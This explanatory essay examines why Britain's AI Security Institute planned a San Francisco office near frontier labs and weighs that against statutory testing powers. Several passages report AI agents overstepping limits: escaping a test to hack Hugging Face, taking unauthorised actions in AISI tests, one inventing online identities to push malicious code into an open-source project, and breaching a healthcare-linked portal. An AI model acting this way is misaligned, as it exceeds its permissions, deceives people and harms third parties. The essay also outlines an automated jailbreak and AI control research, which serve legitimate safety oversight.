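# Why governments set up AI safety bodies in the AI hubs of other countries

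## The British plan for an office in San Francisco

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. In May 2024 it announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models it tests, are based.

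The British plan was to open a permanent branch of a domestic research body in San Francisco, where American companies develop the technology that the body studies. An overseas office of this kind, staffed by technical people, is less familiar than the embassies and trade missions that governments routinely keep abroad. Its staff would also be working in the United States, whose government has its own interest in who sees American models and when.

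The institute changed its name in February 2025, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. The initials AISI serve for both.

### What AISI does

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. These are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Malaysian paper The Star, reports Sunak's recollection that the pace of development had surprised even the lab heads. The government had almost nobody who could check what they told it. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's new AI safety effort in June 2023, the science department employed one AI researcher, as he wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

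That effort began as the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak made it permanent in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, already listed leading AI companies among the institute's partners. AISI became a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it is part of the civil service and not an independent agency. The AI Security Institute says it researches what advanced AI can do, develops and tests ways of reducing the risks, and works with developers and other governments to influence how companies build the technology.

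Much of AISI's work consists of attacking models to find weaknesses. The New York Times article opens with four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. AISI passes such findings to the company, whose engineers try to fix the weakness and report back. Other tests measure models' abilities rather than their safeguards. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less time than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker needs.

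Anyone can run tests like these on a model that is already on sale. In April 2024, AISI tested publicly available models for skill in hacking, chemistry and biology, for their ability to act autonomously, and for the strength of their safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals, worked on them. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before the lab releases it, is more valuable and more delicate. The lab can still fix a fault, add a safeguard or hold the release back. But the lab has to agree to the testing, because only it has the model.

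AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Changing that would take legislation. The arrangement dates from Bletchley, where Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with eleven countries to collaborate on safety evaluations. By the spring of 2024, AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, and Hogarth described "real engagement" from the leading companies.

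Since then, AISI has gained considerable access to models through the labs' goodwill. According to DSIT (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. But the labs decide how much access to give. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies train their leading models. Access can also stop, as it did for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked the labs to hold back new models.

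Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September 2026 (*AI safety and ARIA governance*). She raised an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. She asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

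An office in San Francisco would have had no power to inspect anything, and its staff could have had only as much access to unreleased models as the labs allowed. Anything the office added would have had to come from the people AISI could hire, their contacts, and how readily others talked to them.

### Why the labs are in the Bay Area

An AI hub is a city or region where frontier labs and the workers they need are concentrated. The San Francisco Bay Area is by far the largest. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs within an hour's drive.

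AI labs cluster around San Francisco for reasons that are mostly older than the current wave of AI. Stanford and Berkeley train researchers there, the venture capital industry grew up alongside the chip and software companies, and those companies employed thousands of machine-learning engineers before OpenAI existed. California also does not enforce most non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, so people move between firms easily and take what they know with them. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and set up in the same city. Once enough labs are in one place, a new lab has good reason to set up there, because the people it wants to hire already live nearby.

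London is a smaller AI hub than San Francisco and is built largely around Google DeepMind, so AISI had one frontier lab nearby. OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two labs whose chief executives had visited Downing Street, were eight time zones away in San Francisco.

### The announcement of 20 May 2024

The British and American governments laid the groundwork for the office in April 2024, when they signed a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that normally has no legal force. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they promised that their AI safety institutes would share information and exchange expert staff.

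Britain announced the office on 20 May, the day before a second international AI summit opened in Seoul. AISI published its first results from testing models that day, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced a partnership with Canada's institute that included routes for temporary staff postings. Hogarth's report also covered the open-source release of Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. According to BusinessCloud, Donelan called the San Francisco plan British leadership in AI "in action".

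In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that a base there would help it recruit more first-rate people, work side by side with its American counterpart and engage more with "the wider AI research community". Hogarth's progress report gives only the first two reasons, saying that AISI wanted to keep working "hand in glove" with the Americans and to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic.

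Neither version names the labs, but the government's publicity mentions them. *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Specifier that closely follows the official wording, says the UK will tap the Bay Area's tech talent, cement relations with the United States and engage with "the world's largest AI labs" in both London and San Francisco. Journalists put more emphasis on the companies. The Independent's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* says the aim was to get closer to the tech giants of Silicon Valley, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* describes AISI as making further inroads with Anthropic and OpenAI.

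The difference between contact with "the wider AI research community" and contact with the labs matters for judging the plan. That community includes university groups, non-profit evaluators and independent researchers, all of whom a visiting official can meet without anyone's permission. Contact with the labs has separate benefits and risks, and supporters and critics of such offices disagree about it more than any other part of the case. The three reasons usually given for the office (hiring, the labs and the United States) are more the government's than the institute's.

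The office was to open that summer under a research director, and its first recruits would be a team of technical staff. It would complement the London headquarters, which was to keep growing, and would share research and run joint evaluations of models with the Americans, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. At the time, AISI was advertising for research engineers and research scientists in London and promised San Francisco vacancies "soon".

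The plan was ambitious for such a small organisation. AISI had initial funding of £100 million and just over 30 technical researchers, all recruited within a year. Even a team of five or six in California would have equalled about a sixth of its technical staff, and would have been in a time zone eight hours behind the colleagues it was supposed to work with.

### What became of the office

Public evidence that the office opened is hard to find, including any opening notice, headcount, cost or record of the research director who was to lead it. A parliamentary answer or an entry in the departmental accounts could still show whether it opened, so what follows is an inference from several partial records.

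Two days after the announcement, Sunak called a general election, which his party lost in July 2024. The office was due to open that summer, as its political sponsors left government and new ministers revised DSIT's priorities. No published source links the office's fate to the change of government, though the change is an obvious possible cause.

AISI was in San Francisco that year for an invitation-only conference on AI safety, announced on 19 September and scheduled for 21 and 22 November. A member of the public soon asked how much public money would be spent on it, and the department released part of the information in DSIT's *Response* (2024). A two-day conference does not require a permanent office, so it is not evidence that one had opened. The headline of the Electronic Specifier article is not good evidence either. It refers to the government opening the institute in San Francisco,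 but the text beneath it describes a plan for the summer.

DSIT's annual reports would be the natural place to record a first overseas branch. DSIT's *Performance report* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025, the whole period in which the office should have started work. Its review of the year includes AISI's new name and a new team on criminal misuse of AI, which works with the Home Office on fraud and other crimes. A year later, the department's top official listed AISI's achievements: the models tested, the access agreements, a first report on trends in frontier AI, and the growth in staff. Neither list mentions San Francisco. Omission from a list of highlights is weak evidence on its own, but it is a little stronger here because ministers had presented the office as a milestone and had every reason to report reaching it.

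The AI Security Institute's recruitment page also gives no sign of a San Francisco office. In November 2026 the page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offered new staff a modern office in central London or a desk in government buildings in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol. The only mention of working abroad was "flexibility for occasional remote work". This does not prove that an office never existed or that one has closed. AISI had no technical vacancies open at the time, and a handful of people in California, perhaps on contracts with a British consulate, might not appear on a page about British pensions and parental leave. Still, AISI competes with the labs for researchers, so it would have good reason to advertise a San Francisco posting if it had one.

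The long New York Times profile of May 2026 describes an organisation on Parliament Square with roughly 100 employees and does not mention an overseas site. Together, these records make it unlikely that AISI runs a San Francisco branch of any size today. They do not rule out that a few staff worked there for a time in 2024 or 2025.

The institutions on both sides of the plan have since changed. Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, announced AISI's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he argued that Britain could not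 have the prosperity it wanted from AI without mitigating the risks. Fortune (2025) thought the revised mission looked like part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump's AI policy, which is compatible with Kyle's explanation. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the partner that AISI had wanted to sit beside, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government had also scrapped DSIT by August 2026, when Henry de Zoete, who had helped to set up AISI, became the institute's director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

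AISI grew quickly without any visible help from California. DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff in July 2026, over three times as many as at the time of the announcement. The New York Times figure of roughly 100 was for all employees, so either one count is imprecise or the two used different definitions. The department has set aside £240 million for AISI within its research budget for the four years to March 2030, while the New York Times put government funding for the institute at £360 million without giving a period. Neither figure shows overseas spending separately.

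AISI tripled its technical staff and obtained Mythos while apparently based in London. This weakens the more urgent version of the 2024 case, that AISI needed to be in San Francisco to hire well and stay close to the labs. AISI might have done even better with an office near the labs. The British record cannot rule that out, because there is no known period when the office was operating to compare with the years without it.

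## The case for opening an office near the labs

Michelle Donelan, the responsible minister, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, argued for the San Francisco office in May 2024. In the press release, which SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024) reprints in full, Donelan said that Britain had built the world's leading government AI research team in London in just over a year. The office was meant to extend what that team could do, and neither Donelan nor Hogarth presented it as a fix for a problem.

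In an interview with the technology news site TechCrunch, Donelan gave the same three reasons: hiring, the labs and the United States. She acknowledged that several of the companies already had bases in Britain, but thought a base in California would also be useful.

All three reasons are claims about cause and effect, and each rests on an assumption that could be false. Ministers also cared about Britain's standing among the governments that deal with AI, though they said so less directly.

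### Hiring people who will not move

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and the labs want to hire them too. Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that every part of AI safety was short of staff, and that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially for senior researchers. Irving was one of those senior researchers himself, having led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the institute. With so few candidates, an employer loses a lot by ruling out even a few.

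Some researchers won't join the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) if they have to move to London. A researcher in Berkeley may have a partner with a job there, children at school or a parent to look after, and might accept government pay for a few years but refuse to move eight time zones as well. Nationality is a smaller obstacle, since AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and can sponsor their visas. With an office in San Francisco, AISI could offer such researchers a job without asking them to move.

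In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving announced that he was leaving the institute, where he had become chief scientist, to return to the Bay Area for family reasons. He called the job his favourite to date, said his reasons for joining still held, and agreed to continue as an adviser. An office in San Francisco might have kept him on the staff, although he also planned to start a nonprofit research organisation and might have left anyway.

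An office could also help AISI recruit people to work in London. Irving wrote that people often asked him why he had gone into government, many because they were thinking of doing the same. Before deciding, he had consulted a lot of people, and all but one thought AISI the better choice. If senior researchers decide by talking to others, it helps to have AISI staff living among them. A lab engineer who would never search British civil service vacancies might still ask a friend what the work is like, and some who asked might be willing to move to London.

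The argument holds only if enough good researchers would take the job in California but not in Britain. AISI could already hire those willing to move to London, and an office in San Francisco would not change the salary, the security checks or the pace of government that put others off. Donelan and Hogarth did not estimate how many researchers would join only if they could work in California.

### Seeing what the labs are building

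Before releasing a model, a lab decides what to train, looks at early results, builds safeguards and chooses what to tell the public. An official who depends on published papers and product launches learns about these steps afterward, often too late to prepare a suitable test.

Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, was worried about this delay. In the May 2024 progress report, he wrote that the big developers were beginning to focus on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He said this left the institute uncertain what models would be able to do by the end of the following year. The institute was already building tests of whether agents could help with cybercrime from start to finish. Such tests take time to write, so it helps the people writing them to learn early that a lab has changed direction.

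Testers also need to know what defences a lab has, because that affects how they work. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explained that where a lab has already deployed safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon, AISI can concentrate on breaking them. But AISI began its research on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it does not behave as intended, before any developer had such measures, so its researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind.

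Supporters of an office think people share much of this information informally. A lab may send its policy staff to a formal meeting with an account that its lawyers have approved, while an engineer at a seminar or dinner may mention that a training run went better than expected or that everyone is now working on agents. Such remarks can be useful even if none of them is secret, because an official who hears several knows what to ask about at the next formal meeting.

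Governments have reason to want sources other than a company's prepared account even if the company is honest. Irving wrote that most lab employees and leaders mean well, but that market forces constantly push them to favour speed over caution. He therefore saw great value in bringing risks and uncertainties into the open, where governments could take them into account.

Regular contact is also supposed to make the labs more willing to share. A lab takes a risk with its most valuable property when it sends an unreleased model to outsiders. Its staff will find this easier if they know the testers and have seen them handle earlier findings with care. They may then send the next model sooner, allow more days for testing or explain more about how the safeguards work. The AI Security Institute now says that close collaboration with the companies gives it "privileged access to their development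 approaches" and lets it support their decisions on safety.

When Britain announced the office, three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to for their latest models, according to Politico reporting cited by Computer Weekly. Critics of the voluntary system took this as a reason to legislate, but supporters of the office could argue that it showed the need to invest in the relationship with the labs.

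The argument works only if lab employees are free and willing to tell officials something useful. Their contracts usually forbid them to discuss unreleased products, and the employees an official befriends at a seminar rarely decide which government receives a model. The argument also assumes that familiarity will make the labs more open without making the officials more lenient.

### Working in step with the Americans

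Hogarth wrote that the April 2024 memorandum had "soldered together" the British and American institutes. The two institutes had committed to making their work on tests, standards and research compatible, so that either could run the other's tests and rely on its results.

Joint testing is hard to coordinate. If the two institutes want to measure how well an unreleased model can break into a computer network, they have to agree on the instructions it receives, the tools it may use, the number of attempts it gets and what counts as success. A small difference in any of these can change the score. When a problem comes up in San Francisco at three in the afternoon, it is eleven at night in London, and the answer arrives the next day. Testers may have only a few days, though AISI has met a short timetable from London. According to The Star, it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic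 announced the model.

A British team in the United States could settle such questions the same afternoon. It could also work alongside American colleagues for months at a time, and people who work together for that long tend to adopt the same methods, including unwritten habits. Inspect, AISI's testing software, gave the two sides a common starting point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States.

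Hogarth expected the labs to benefit as well. He wanted a network of national institutes that would divide the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with governments on testing. A lab that received requests from ten countries, each with its own tests and security rules, would have good reason to refuse most of them, but it could more easily accept a single request from two institutes with a common method. Working more closely with the Americans could therefore improve Britain's access to the labs, which was a large part of the office's purpose.

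The case for an office near the labs depends on two conditions. The first is that the US institute's staff are within easy reach of San Francisco. This was uncertain because the institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has its headquarters in Maryland. Maryland is five hours behind London and three hours ahead of San Francisco, so a British office in California would have reduced the time difference with colleagues in Maryland by only two hours. The second condition is that the host government wants a foreign government's testers close to its companies. Donelan and Hogarth had no particular reason to doubt this in the spring of 2024, when the US government had just signed an agreement to exchange staff.

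### Britain's standing

From the beginning, in November 2023, the UK government said that it was creating the institute to cement Britain's position as a world leader in AI safety. When Donelan announced the office, she said that it would pave the way for other countries "to tap into our expertise". She also said that opening overseas and building on the alliance with the United States were central to her plan for new international standards on AI safety, which she was about to discuss at the Seoul summit.

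The case rests on Britain's position as a middle power in AI, a country with some influence but without the companies or the market of the United States or China. Britain cannot set the terms for American labs on its own, but it can know more than other governments about what those labs are building. An office near the labs would keep that knowledge current and make it visible. Governments without such access would then come to Britain for advice, which would give it a say in international standards that its size alone would not earn.

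Donelan was also competing with Brussels. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she told MPs that EU officials had said their own AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years, whereas the British institute could already evaluate models. The committee's chair then asked how a one-clause bill requiring existing regulators to have regard to the government's AI principles would stifle innovation. Journalists also connected the institute with Britain's approach to regulation when the office was announced. NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco*, a reprint of a CNBC report, mentioned the expansion in its headline alongside scrutiny of Britain's "regulatory shortcomings". Ministers could cite the California office when asked why Britain had no AI law, which would have been convenient for them even if every other argument for the office was sound.

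Britain still wants international standing on AI safety, although the ministers who announced the office have gone. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with a leading role, although the article's full title also refers to a sharp turn in policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, many of which had British help. In 2026 Britain signed an agreement on AI security with Australia. ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* quotes the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that no country could tackle the risks alone. Hogarth had written almost exactly the same thing two years earlier. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human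 control, calls for global action* (2026) reports his appeal alongside AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations". A prime minister has more authority to make such an appeal if his own officials have tested the models.

All this supports opening an office in San Francisco only if the office makes other governments value British advice more. They may care only about the quality of the tests, wherever AISI runs them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can act as an honest broker because it is not the product of either AI superpower. A British team working alongside American officials in an American city might find that role harder to play.

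### Why dependence on goodwill strengthens the case

The case for an office near the labs depends on what kind of body is opening it. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* puts research and development first among the British institute's functions and regulation first among those of the EU's AI Office. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including those based in California. The AI Office can send that demand from Brussels, and the company has to answer even if it has never met the AI Office's staff.

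AISI has to ask labs to agree to early testing. Each time a lab agrees, it gives up some of its engineers' time, risks leaks and may have to delay a release. In return, it gets free expert testing. Whether the lab thinks this is worthwhile depends partly on how much trouble the testers cause and how far it trusts them, and meeting often can reduce the trouble and build trust. Bloom, who leads a team at AISI, gives a similar account in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*. He thinks the institute's strong relationships with labs, government and technical talent put it in a good position to influence the field, and that when political will is low, it can help by making the safer course easier for labs to take.

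The office also fitted the government's policy on legislation. Hogarth's report warned that regulating too early or too broadly could damage innovation, and said that AISI's core work was to assess the risks so that policymakers had the facts. Because the government was putting off legislation until it understood the technology, it needed a way to learn about it, and the companies had most of the knowledge.

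The same reasoning would be somewhat weaker if AISI became more like a regulator, which TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving* suggested might happen. Engineers would probably say less over dinner to someone whose employer could fine their company, although officials who already knew the labs would have a better idea of which documents to demand.

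## The case for staying at home or relying on law

Some opponents of an overseas office would keep the money and staff in London and try to bring more of the AI industry there. Others think the testers' location matters less than whether the law lets them test a model against a company's wishes. The two views are compatible, but they lead to different policies, and a government trying to attract AI labs may be slow to pass laws the labs dislike.

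### What a second site costs

A research director who can run a team in San Francisco could have run one in London instead, and an overseas office also takes up the time of staff who stay at home. Someone in London has to supervise the team abroad, and someone has to set up premises and computers secure enough for unreleased models. Because San Francisco is eight hours behind, joint meetings fall at the end of the London day. A large organisation can absorb this extra work, but AISI had only about thirty technical staff in 2024, and in a team that small the people organising the office are probably also the people who should be writing the tests.

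The main resource the office takes from other work is therefore senior people's time. Money has become less of a constraint. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Experienced testers are harder to find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. Their examples are turning AISI into a research funder and having it lead the use of AI in public services, but a branch in California would draw on the same people.

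Much of the testing depends more on access to the model than on being near the company. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, as Hersey reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024). Its more recent work is much more demanding. Over four days in July 2026, it ran 122 tests of agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with the companies' filters against hacking switched off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the tests. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos tried unsuccessfully to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. There is no sign that AISI needed to be in the companies' city to do this work.

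### Bringing the labs to London

London has much more of the AI industry than it had in May 2024. Google DeepMind employs about 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would make London its largest research hub outside the United States, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said staff there would "own key components" of its frontier research. Two months later OpenAI took its first permanent London office, in King's Cross. The office has room for 544 people, compared with about 200 now, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

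Anthropic announced its own expansion in the same week. It has more than 200 people in London and has taken space for 800, also in the King's Cross area, where Google and Meta have offices, according to The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026). The Canadian lab Cohere is tripling its London office, as Young reported in *Cohere triples its London base to cash in on Britain's sovereign AI* (2026). AI firms took more than 700,000 square feet of London offices in the first half of 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Koopman's *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (2026). An AISI researcher on Parliament Square can reach King's Cross in about twenty minutes.

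The British government has sought to attract this industry since early 2025, when the AI Opportunities Action Plan set the aim of creating "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world", as Peter Kyle put it in his statement to the UK Parliament. Ministers have also pursued individual companies. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. British officials saw a chance to attract the company. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock listing. Downing Street backed the plans, and officials meant to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May, according to National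 Technology's *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, reportedly wrote to Amodei as well.

The government's contribution to the expansion is unclear. Anthropic announced its new office in mid-April, over a month before the planned meeting. Rowan Wilkinson, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, told The National that the quarrel with Washington might have sped up the move, but that Anthropic would probably have made it within a few years anyway because of the economics and the supply of skilled people.

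The companies are also paying for safety work in Britain. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are backing a £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity, as Koopman reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (2026). Koopman's *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker, is investing $250 million in British AI safety research, and that the investment drew a warning about deeper dependence on American technology. AISI has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. Projects like these give scientists from the labs a reason to spend time with British researchers without Britain having to rent an office in San Francisco.

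The policy has had setbacks. A week before OpenAI announced its permanent office, it paused its main British data centre project, blaming energy costs and regulation. The newcomers also compete for staff with AISI, which hires from the same pool on a civil service budget. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes the boom as squeezing local start-ups.

### What London and remote testing leave out

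Supporters of an office in San Francisco can still point out that the people at OpenAI and Anthropic who decide which models to train and when to release them mostly work in that city. There is no public evidence yet that the labs' new London offices will have that authority. OpenAI's 200 people in London include customer support, policy and sales staff, and in February it had only around 30 researchers there. Google DeepMind is the exception, since it is based in London.

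Remote testing also has limits. A test shows how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of, but it reveals little about how the company uses the model internally or what its engineers expect from the next one. In the July tests, AISI could count the unauthorised actions while working from London, but explaining them would probably require knowing how the companies trained the models. Someone who works with the lab's engineers every week can ask why an agent did something odd and change the next test accordingly.

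This reply is reasonable but incomplete. The labs choose not to share their training methods with AISI, and it isn't obvious that an office nearby would change that. Engineers can also answer questions on a video call. An office would add whatever people say only in person, and nobody has measured how much that is.

### A legal right to test

Most of the criticism in 2024 was about law. Critics complained that Britain had introduced no formal rules for AI while the European Union was moving ahead quickly, according to a news report on the San Francisco plan carried by the website Newsio. These critics thought the office would not address the lack of rules, since AISI would be moving closer to companies that could still refuse to let it in.

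The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the problem soon afterwards, during an election campaign. It was worried by reports that AISI could not get access to some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. It wanted AISI to publish which models it had tested before release, a summary of the results, and whether it had asked for changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* quotes the committee's chair, Greg Clark, calling on the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models, and to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Naming companies would have needed no new law and cost much less than an overseas office.

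The argument for a statute is that voluntary access is least reliable when testing is most needed, because a lab has the strongest reason to refuse if it suspects its model will do badly or if it is racing a rival to release. A legal duty would apply to that lab and to every competitor, so a company would not fall behind its rivals by waiting for the testers. The duty would also survive a change of chief executive or minister, which access based on friendships between officials and engineers may not.

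A law could also settle what happens after a bad result. AISI has said it will not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, so the company decides what to do with the findings, and an office in San Francisco would not have changed that.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to legislate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill in preparation on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, and officials told MLex, Hersey's publication, that a law would make it easier to work with more companies. More than two years later, Britain has no such law, and *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) criticises ministers for still refusing to commit to one.

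### The 2026 argument about what AISI is for

Ministers defended the voluntary system in the summer of 2026. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave AISI their recent core models before deployment, though he did not rule out legislation. A month earlier, a peer calling for a statute had told the House of Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, considered the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

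Pressure for legislation grew after the summer's incidents with AI agents. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government would not support the bill but was looking at narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. By late October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose.

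The strongest official case for law came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praised AISI's work and wanted it protected. But they pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI judges a model more dangerous than its maker does. They found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and of any power to restrict or halt a deployment.

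Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing a day earlier, also thought AISI could no longer count on the labs' goodwill, particularly after the 17-day hold on new models that autumn. But their main remedy is for AISI to depend less on seeing models early. They want it to help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers, which they say provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. AISI could help set the requirements for checking AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. They also want AISI to research neglected topics, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

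Most of that work would be in Britain. If AISI went this way, an office near OpenAI and Anthropic would be less useful than it looked in 2024. But firms that check finished products cannot tell ministers what is coming next. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also accept that widening AISI's remit would take a political decision.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has so far chosen something in between. On 30 November he told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He is asking companies to be open and offering them AISI's help, without compelling them. The cyber security bill he promised to pass covers the defences of essential services, data centres and IT providers. Experts working inside a lab would be closer to it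 than officials in a nearby office, so his suggestion revives the aim of being present, but in a different way from the one ministers proposed in 2024.

### How far British law reaches

A country can make a foreign company obey only if the company wants something there or has something to lose there. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, but a lab would then weigh its British revenue against the delay, the risk of a leak and the precedent for other countries. It might comply, or it might release the model everywhere else first. The European Union has more leverage to make similar demands because its market is much larger.

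Keeping a model off the British market also does not protect Britain from it. Someone abroad can use it to attack a British network, and once an open-weight model is released for anyone to download and run, nobody can recall it. In a case of this kind, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system in June 2026, but the breach did not become public until September. An OpenAI executive has since said that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Labs may accept a duty to report fairly readily because it is a small burden, but they would probably be less willing to hand over their most valuable unreleased product.

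To get more leverage, the same Australian inquiry recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. Britain could try something similar. A company with 800 desks in King's Cross has staff, leases and contracts within reach of British courts, so the policy of attracting labs could make a testing law easier to enforce. It could also make ministers less willing to pass one, for fear of losing the offices. Such a law would probably burden Google DeepMind most, because it has the most to lose in Britain, and would burden a competitor with a sales team there much less.

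Law would not settle a clash with Washington either. If the White House asked a lab to withhold a model that British law required it to submit, the lab would have to defy one of the two governments, and most of its people and assets are in America. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China to achieve the global rules Burnham hopes for.

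### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of an overseas office mostly want the same thing, a government that finds out about dangerous models in time to act. They disagree about these questions of fact:

- How many good researchers would work for AISI in the Bay Area but not in London? If there are only a handful, the office isn't worth a senior person's time.
- What do officials learn from living near a lab that they could not learn from remote tests, scheduled calls and the lab's London staff?
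- Who decides whether AISI sees an unreleased model? Personal contact may help if engineers and safety teams have a say. It will help much less if the decision belongs to executives and lawyers, or to the White House.
- Does the American government want British testers close to its companies, and would having them there make it more cooperative in a dispute?
- Do testers who see a lab's staff every week become slower to report bad results, or do they get better at finding them?
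- Will the labs' London offices come to include people with authority over training and release?
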